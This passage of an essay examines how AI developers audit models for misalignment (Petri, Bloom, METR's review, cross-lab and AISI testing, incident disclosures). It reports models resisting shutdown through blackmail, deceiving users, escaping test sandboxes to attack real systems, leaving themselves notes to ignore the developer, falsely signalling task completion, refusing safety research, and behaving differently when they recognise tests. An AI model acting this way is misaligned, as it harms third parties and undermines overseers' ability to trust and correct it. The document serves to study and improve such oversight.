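3. *Play the other parts.* As the user, the auditor asks for something routine, such as a summary of the documents for tomorrow's meeting. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
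4. *Adapt.* The auditor can carry on, end the conversation, or go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. *Score.* The judge rates the transcript from 0 to 1 on a list of qualities, such as deception and sycophancy.
6. *Read.* Researchers use the scores and summaries to find the transcripts most worth reading.

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. The instructions covered behaviours including deception, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, cooperation with harmful requests, resistance to shutdown, power-seeking and "reward hacking" (meeting the literal terms of a task but not its intent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, slightly below GPT-5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the highest, at more than 0.4.

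Anthropic's model came first in the company's own test, which is a reason for some caution. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions, for a total of 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every instruction once on each target, and three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. This produced 181 × 2 = 362 transcripts and 362 × 3 = 1,086 judgements per target.

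The average scores mean little by themselves because they depend on how many scenarios invite the behaviour being scored. Suppose a model gets the worst possible sycophancy score, 1, in four of 111 scenarios and 0 in the others. Its average is 4 ÷ 111 = 0.036, about the same as the worst averages in the 2025 run. If 40 of the scenarios had invited flattery, the same model might have averaged 0.36. Anthropic calls this aspect of the scores "largely arbitrary" and uses them mainly to compare models tested with the same instructions.

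### Bloom counts how often a behaviour occurs

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring a single behaviour closely. A researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. One agent works out what the description covers, and another invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. A third acts out the scenarios with the target model, much as Petri's auditor does. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that scored at least 7.

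Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when asked to judge neutrally. They ran 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. Devising and generating the four tests took only a few days.

That speed makes it much easier to start testing a behaviour that everyone considers important but that has no test yet. But Bloom works only for behaviour that shows up in a simulation. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, such as dealings with real people, and that its judges may be unable to verify difficult mathematics.

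Bloom's developers also checked whether it could find behaviours they had planted. They used a system prompt to give a Claude model one of ten quirks, such as becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, and compared it with the same model without the prompt. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten quirks.

### Do AI judges agree with people?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had several models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to the researchers' scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's with 0.75. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and 1 means they are identical.

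A judge can rank transcripts in the same order as people do and still get the rate of bad behaviour wrong. Suppose people give four transcripts 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the judge gives them 6, 5, 2 and 1. The correlation is 1, but people score half the transcripts 7 or above and the judge scores none that high. Gupta and colleagues looked for errors of this kind by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

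This is encouraging, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so there were only three or four for each. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by these two Claude models, which probably helped them rank highest. A judge may do worse on a behaviour that nobody has used to refine its instructions.

In a separate check, each judge scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Consistent scores make models easier to compare, but they can still be wrong if a judge repeats the same mistake.

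*Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the page for Petri's rival SimpleAudit, sets three requirements for an auditing tool. Safe and unsafe models must get different scores, the differences must come mainly from the model under test, and repeated runs must give similar results. According to SimpleAudit's developers, Petri meets all three. A tool could meet these requirements and still fail to test for an important behaviour.

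### What people still choose

People write Petri's instructions and decide which qualities the judge scores. When writing instructions, Anthropic's staff spend most of their time brainstorming a wide range of situations, including some that may matter only for future models. They draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then draft instructions, drop the redundant or unclear ones, try the rest on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts.

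The 70 instructions added to Petri in January 2026 include scenarios in which AI agents collude with each other, a model receives private information that could clear somebody of blame, and a model can call on another that has no safety training. A person had to think of each one, so Petri is unlikely to test whether a model nudges people to borrow money unless somebody writes an instruction about it.

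Petri would have had a good chance of catching the flattery in GPT-4o, because its standard definition of sycophancy includes excessive praise. But Anthropic released Petri about five months after that episode, when developers already knew to look for flattery. Petri and Bloom mostly help developers test more widely for problems that somebody has already named.

Other parts of Petri are less restricted. The auditor invents the details, so it may create a situation that isn't in its instruction, and it can follow up on a surprising answer. Two of the judge's scores, "misaligned behavior" and "unprompted initiative", are broad enough to cover some behaviours that have no name. Anthropic also invites outsiders to contribute instructions, which could bring in concerns that its staff don't share.

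### Findings nobody had asked for

The published results include a few surprises, all about behaviours that researchers had already named. Anthropic had described whistleblowing in its system card for Claude 4, before Petri's release, and saw it again in several models during Petri's first broad run. Researchers then changed one detail of the scenario at a time. Models reported wrongdoing less often when they had less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders were not involved in it. They sometimes tried to report harmless conduct, such as a company pouring clean water into the sea or sweetening its candy with sugar. Anthropic suspects the models were following a familiar story rather than weighing the harm.

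When researchers tested Bloom on copies of a Claude model with planted quirks, the tool detected every quirk except self-promotion. They read the transcripts and found, to their surprise, that the ordinary Claude model promoted itself about as often as the copy with the quirk.

In *Petri 2.0*, xAI's Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. In the transcripts, the model repeatedly did things nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when asked. Petri already scored unrequested action and deception separately, but people had to read the transcripts to see that the two occurred together.

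In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that Vending-Bench 2 had revealed mildly concerning behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that the company would not have expected from the results of its main alignment assessment. Vending-Bench 2 is a capability test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. To catch such cases, a developer could have someone check capability tests for odd behaviour as well as for scores.

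### How the audits support a risk rating

In its February report, Anthropic used the alignment assessment to argue that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. The argument had three parts: earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no sign of such goals, the assessment of Opus 4.6 found none, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. Anthropic did not consider any one part sufficient on its own. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders.

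Anthropic was less sure about dangerous behaviour that appears only in particular situations. It wrote that this part of its case "depends more on the precise distribution of scenarios we test" and assumed that rare forms of such behaviour might remain undiscovered. The choice of scenarios therefore affects how confident readers can be in the risk rating.

New tests can reveal problems in older models. In the same report, such tests showed that both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which was already in wide use, were too willing to help with harmful requests when operating a computer through its screen. In some cases, they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

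Earlier Claude models do much of the checking. For example, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 its full training code and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each reinforcement learning environment was to encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority. According to *Petri*, a set of notes on the tool, the audit of Claude Mythos Preview used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Anthropic's August Risk Report also includes a section for Claude's own review of the company's assessment of misalignment.

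Human review is meant to limit this reliance. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts carefully as well as tracking scores, and a small team could read the 362 transcripts that Petri 2.0 produces for one model. But in larger audits, people have to rely on the judge to select which transcripts they read, so they may never read a conversation that it doesn't flag.

### When a model recognises a test

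A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Gupta and colleagues found that Grok 4 and three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) repeatedly showed awareness of being evaluated, while the other models they tested did not. In February Anthropic reported that this awareness moderately affected Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with harmful requests.

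Anthropic has tried to make its simulations more convincing. For *Petri 2.0*, staff added more realistic detail to the instructions, and a separate model checked each of the auditor's moves and sent back implausible ones for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The new instructions alone reduced it by 21.7% and the checking alone by 37.2%.

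An example with invented numbers shows how much that could help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use and in 1% of the tests it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of them, the measured rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. Cutting recognition by 47.3%, to about 21%, raises the measured rate to 8.1%, which is closer to the true rate of 10%.

The changes also led some models to overlook the more realistic opportunities to misbehave, because these appeared among ordinary material. Anthropic could count only the cases in which a model mentioned the test. It expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but has no firm evidence of how much. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which uses the system prompt and software that the model runs with in real use. This should remove some of the clues, though the auditor still has to invent the people and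 events.

Training may also produce good scores without producing good behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to game alignment benchmarks. In February, Anthropic partly addressed this concern by saying that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the specific test scenarios, and that many of them are new in each run. However, it had trained the model on separate artificial data about some of the same behaviours, such as sycophancy, though not about the most serious kinds of sabotage.

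### Auditors with the same blind spots

An auditor may miss a fault because it has the same fault or treats it as normal. Bloom gives some evidence of how much the choice of auditor matters. Gupta and colleagues had four auditor models run the same scenarios on a model with a planted quirk, and used the same judge throughout. When the quirk was increasing cheerfulness, the gap between the quirky model and the ordinary one was only about one point with GPT-5 as auditor, compared with about six points with the other auditors. A developer that used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the two models were nearly the same.

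*Petri 2.0* uses auditors and judges from several companies, which is a sensible response but can't help with a weakness that most models share. In Bloom's experiments, the researchers also told the auditors which quirk to look for. Without that help, an auditor has to notice by itself that something is odd.

### Real incidents outside the audits

Tests of hacking ability revealed some of the most serious behaviour in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that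 the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept harmful code.

Anthropic and AISI each judged Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum reports that the two teams disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If experts can't settle this for a known incident, a good audit score for a new model is hard to interpret.

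The audits had found the underlying tendencies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier system cards. But ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk after the incidents, so the company had apparently not realized how serious these tendencies could become.

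The search for other incidents also showed the limits of automated review. AI agents had searched transcripts of Anthropic's hacking tests and found the three break-ins that the company first reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore didn't know about it when it rated that model's risk in February.

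The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about that kind of incident, because an internet address is easy to search for. Subtle deception leaves no such sign, so a search for it would depend much more on the model reviewing the transcripts.

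In all four incidents, Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. A model that believes it is being tested may therefore be less careful in some settings, so researchers can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

### METR's doubts

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think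 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a serious criticism, because a clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a safe model passes the audit 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 8.6%. If a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to 1.2%. Jurkovic and colleagues did not give such figures, but they doubted that Anthropic's methods were close to the second case.

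If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, because it depends on the models' limits. A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its August report, which is that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

METR calls the review "relatively lightweight". METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the auditing tools itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

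Experiments with planted faults could address METR's doubt more directly, because the researchers know what an audit should find. Bloom's success on nine out of ten quirks is a start, but those quirks came from a system prompt, and Bloom was given a description of each one. In a harder trial, one team would train a fault into a model, and another would run the usual audit without knowing what the fault was or whether there was one.

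## What developers learn from each other and from outside testers

An audit run inside one company is limited to the possibilities that its staff and models come up with. Other developers and government testers may come up with different ones. A company learns most from those who differ from it, but developers seem fairly similar to each other, judging by their published safety policies.

### Twelve similar lists

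METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Domain | Policies that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Hacking | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

Ten of the twelve policies cover both weapons and hacking. An eleventh, from the Canadian developer Cohere, covers hacking by listing malware as a form of misuse. None of the twelve lists sycophancy, though these policies are mostly about severe harm.

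The totals have changed slightly since then. METR used Anthropic's 2025 policy, which covered hacking, but Anthropic's current list of priority threats does not include it. If the other companies have kept their lists, the number covering hacking has fallen to nine. The number covering manipulation has risen to three if one counts the separate framework that OpenAI wrote to meet the EU's Code of Practice.

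Some of the agreement between developers comes from borrowing. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its Preparedness Framework that its criteria drew on Meta's and that its reports parallel Anthropic's. Similar wording in the policies also suggests borrowing. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons was about helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's is about anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Google has Critical Capability Levels and Amazon has Critical Capability Thresholds. The idea of such a policy also came from a single source, METR, which introduced it in 2023.

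When developers borrow from each other's lists of domains, agreement between the lists is weaker evidence that nothing was missed. Suppose a careful team has a 30% chance of overlooking some dangerous domain. If twelve teams drew up their lists independently, the chance that all of them would overlook it is 0.3¹², or about one in two million. If eleven of them copied the twelfth, the chance is still 30%. With three independent lists and nine copies, it is 2.7%. The real number of independent lists is unknown, but it is surely smaller than twelve.

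The lists seem right about much of what they include. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical threshold for hacking in 2026, and Anthropic met its own threshold for AI research a few months later. These results are good evidence for testing those two domains, but they are hardly any evidence about the domains that every company left out, because a company has no threshold in a domain it never tests.

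### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

To learn from each other more directly, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025. Both published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model to keep them from interfering with the tests.

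Each company chose its own domains. The results below come from the report by OpenAI (2025) and from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison.

| Domain | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer over the user | OpenAI | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when the two conflicted, and clearly better than the rest. |
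| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini. |
| Hallucination | OpenAI | The Claude models rarely invented facts, but refused up to 70% of the questions. |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models. |
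| Sycophancy | Anthropic | All models showed some. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse delusions. |
| Whistleblowing | Anthropic | All models did it occasionally, Opus 4 slightly more than the others. |
| Self-preservation | Anthropic | All models tried blackmail when they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. |
| Sabotage | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. |

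OpenAI used "scheming" to mean behaviour such as lying, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking. It ran each model 100 times on each of 13 scenarios, most of them developed against its own smaller reasoning models. In one scenario, a supervisor will unlock a powerful tool only if the model promises not to use it, and the model then finds that using it would produce a much better result. Reasoning did not reliably help, and Opus 4 did worse with it switched on than off.

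Anthropic relied more on open-ended exploration. An AI investigator ran 50 investigations of about 100 turns on each model, and other agents generated thousands of simulated conversations. The most worrying result was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

The scores are a poor way to rank the two companies. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions by using prompts that human red teamers had found to work on particular OpenAI models, so the tests may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI also reviewed many of the apparent jailbreaks by hand and concluded that mistakes by its automatic grader explained most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models did much of the summarising and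 scoring, and most of the test set-ups didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse.

Still, each company published results in which its rival did better. Anthropic, for example, judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. The companies probably did not choose their tests only for good publicity.

### What the exchange added

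The whistleblowing result is the most useful one for choosing domains. Anthropic had first described the behaviour in its own models, and when it ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's models, they did it too. OpenAI could therefore learn that its models had the behaviour without having to discover it by chance, as Anthropic had.

OpenAI described whistleblowing, "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior" as specialised domains outside its internal priorities. It called tests in these areas valuable, mainly because they helped confirm that its models behaved well in unusual situations. It did not promise to add them to its own release tests.

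It is harder to say how much of the rest was new to either company. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's research priorities, and that GPT-5, released three weeks before the reports came out, had already improved on misuse and sycophancy. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay specific attention to how often Claude refused factual questions. On one test, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but the Claude models more often said they didn't know. Whether that is a fault depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the two companies had apparently trained their models with different views on this.

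Nearly all the tests were behaviour evaluations. Neither company tested the other's models in virology or hacking, so the exchange could not have revealed a dangerous ability that the model's own developer had missed. The tests also took place after release, so any surprising result would have concerned models that millions of people were already using.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote of "future iterations", but there does not seem to have been a second round. Government testers have a similar record. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the study found no later exercise.

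Researchers can still test several companies' public models without a formal exchange, as Anthropic has done with Petri. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up earlier tests of models from across the industry, some of which resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It describes four further kinds of failure: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic and one at AISI, the UK institute. Such testing is easier to sustain than a joint exercise because nobody has to agree to it. But the testers rarely get access to a model before its release, or to the hidden reasoning of a rival's model.

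### Looking for sabotage and finding refusals

AISI gets some models early. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the institute tested a snapshot of it along with Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage research meant to make AI models safer.

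They built their scenarios on Petri but replaced its improvised setting with a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as it might run inside the company. In each scenario the test model had to help change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. The researchers varied four things:

- the aim of the research, for example making a model less inclined to protect itself, or simply better at mathematics;
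- the method, for example writing training data or summarising experiments;
- whether the model under study was the test model itself or a different one;
- whether the test model worked alone or with a user.

They found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged a few cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the work at all. They objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, to taking part in their own training, or to making broad changes without human approval. The aim of the research had the largest effect on refusals. Telling the model that the research was about itself had no overall effect, so plain self-interest is not an obvious explanation.

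When the models worked alone, they often refused a task by using the tool for signaling that they had finished, without having attempted it. A developer that counted only completed runs could have mistaken these refusals for successes.

The refusals also occurred outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help an institute researcher with simple text formatting because the text described scenarios for this study. In another case, it agreed to help only after a researcher had written a page of answers explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with that page. Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal, but the cases suggest that the institute noticed the problem because its staff do safety research every day, and a model that refuses to help with it disrupts their work.

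Anthropic considered this the closest thing to a problem its own tests had missed, although it had tested for unnecessary refusals. Its system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, reported that their rate "appeared not to be significantly greater than prior models". That could be true even if the new model had the problem, because one of the prior models, Sonnet 4.5, refused the same kind of work. An overall rate also changes little when a model fails on a small subject. If 10 of a developer's 10,000 harmless test requests are about safety research, refusing all 10 adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the model's overall refusal rate.

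So Anthropic had the right domain on its list, but too few of its tests covered the subject that mattered. Once someone has pointed out a gap like this, a developer can fix it more easily than a missing domain. Anthropic's next major system card, for Opus 4.6, has a section on the institute's testing and a case study of refusals, so the finding may well have changed what the company tested.

I would not conclude from one case that outside testers usually find what developers miss.

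The institute tested for one kind of sabotage in a limited set of scenarios, and Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. They found the refusals by accident. The case still supports giving early access to testers whose daily work differs from the developer's, and letting them report things they weren't asked to look for. The institute also ran the same scenarios on another company's model, GPT-5, which refused far less often. This showed that the refusals did not come only from the way the scenarios were written.

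### OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's search

In July 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic reported that models taking hacking tests had reached the open internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Anthropic looked for such cases because OpenAI had reported one. OpenAI disclosed its case on July 21. On July 23, Anthropic started searching its records and suspended all its hacking evaluations. By July 24, it had found all three incidents it announced on July 30.

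The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic had the evidence in its files for about three months and found it within two days of starting to look. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the test environments had noticed that the machines had internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

This is the clearest case of a signal from one lab helping another find a problem, even though the causes were different. OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic searched for a more general symptom, internet access from a machine that should have had none. It would have found nothing if it had searched only for models exploiting unknown flaws.

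The signal's usefulness still depended on the search that followed, and that search missed the January incident. Anthropic found the incident later, while gathering transcripts for METR. An outside evaluator can therefore help before it has tested anything, just by giving a company a reason to review its records.

Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, though it isn't clear whether Anthropic's appeal influenced this. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several behaviours that other companies could test for. An unreleased model from the Astra family had to summarise its progress during long tasks, and in 27 of these summaries it left itself instructions resembling a jailbreak, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. Other models used an internal software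 store to swap requests and answers between training exercises that should have been separate.

A developer that read this could test for the first behaviour fairly easily by giving a model a task too long to finish in one go, saving the notes the model writes for itself, and checking them for instructions nobody gave. Few people would think of that test unless they had heard of a case.

### Delay and secrecy

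The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents happened in October 2025, and other developers didn't hear of it until about eleven months later. Anthropic acted on the July disclosure in two days. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that companies can respond quickly to a warning and that most of the delay comes before the warning.

OpenAI has since set itself a deadline of six business days to publish straightforward incidents and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complicated cases involving other organisations will take longer. Any employee can flag an incident and, if overruled, appeal to senior leadership. Security and legal obligations can still delay the details, and the procedure is voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there is "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards".

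Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They can share warnings that would be dangerous to publish, and may admit things they wouldn't say in public. But outsiders can't tell how often members use this private channel, and developers outside the Forum may hear nothing. Anthropic says OpenAI's public report prompted its July search, and doesn't mention a warning through the Forum, so the incidents don't show that the private channel works faster than public reporting.

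Companies have some good reasons to stay silent about what they find. Shevlane and colleagues worried in 2023 that news of a new capability might encourage a rival to rush, and the weaknesses in cryptography that the two companies found in 2026 show that attackers could use some findings directly. But a warning can often leave out the dangerous details. If a company said "Our new model is much better than we expected at attacking ciphers, so test yours", other developers would know where to look, and nobody would learn how to break a cipher. Even that would reveal something to a rival or a spy, so the company might send the warning privately first. The warning would still be far more useful to other developers than a full account a year later.

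### When a rival has weaker safeguards

News about another company can also lead a developer to lower its standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision in a footnote, on the grounds that if another company had already created the danger, Anthropic's own contribution would be small.

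These clauses cover safeguards and don't excuse a company from testing. In principle, the same event can lead a developer to test more but use weaker safeguards. Suppose a rival releases a model that is unexpectedly good at forging documents and will do it for anyone. Another developer learns that it should test its own model for forgery, but it may also conclude that restricting that model is pointless, since forgers can use the rival's.

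That second conclusion is sometimes reasonable, depending on what each model can do. If the rival's model can forge a passport but not the supporting bank records, and the developer's own model can do both, removing the safeguards would give forgers an ability they couldn't get from the rival's model. The developer can't know this unless it tests both models for the same abilities. It also has a commercial interest in finding that they are equal, so someone else should check.

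There is little evidence so far that companies drop a domain because a rival has. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion, and OpenAI kept tracking hacking after Anthropic left it off its list of priority threats. The greater danger is probably that companies keep running a test but give its results less weight. A team that expects its company to release the model regardless of the score has little reason to spend weeks trying to get the model's best performance.

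A public comparison of capabilities would make the clauses harder to abuse, because outsiders could check whether the rival's model was as dangerous as the company claimed. These clauses depend on what the models can do, but the 2025 exercise mostly tested how they tended to behave, so it did not provide such a comparison.
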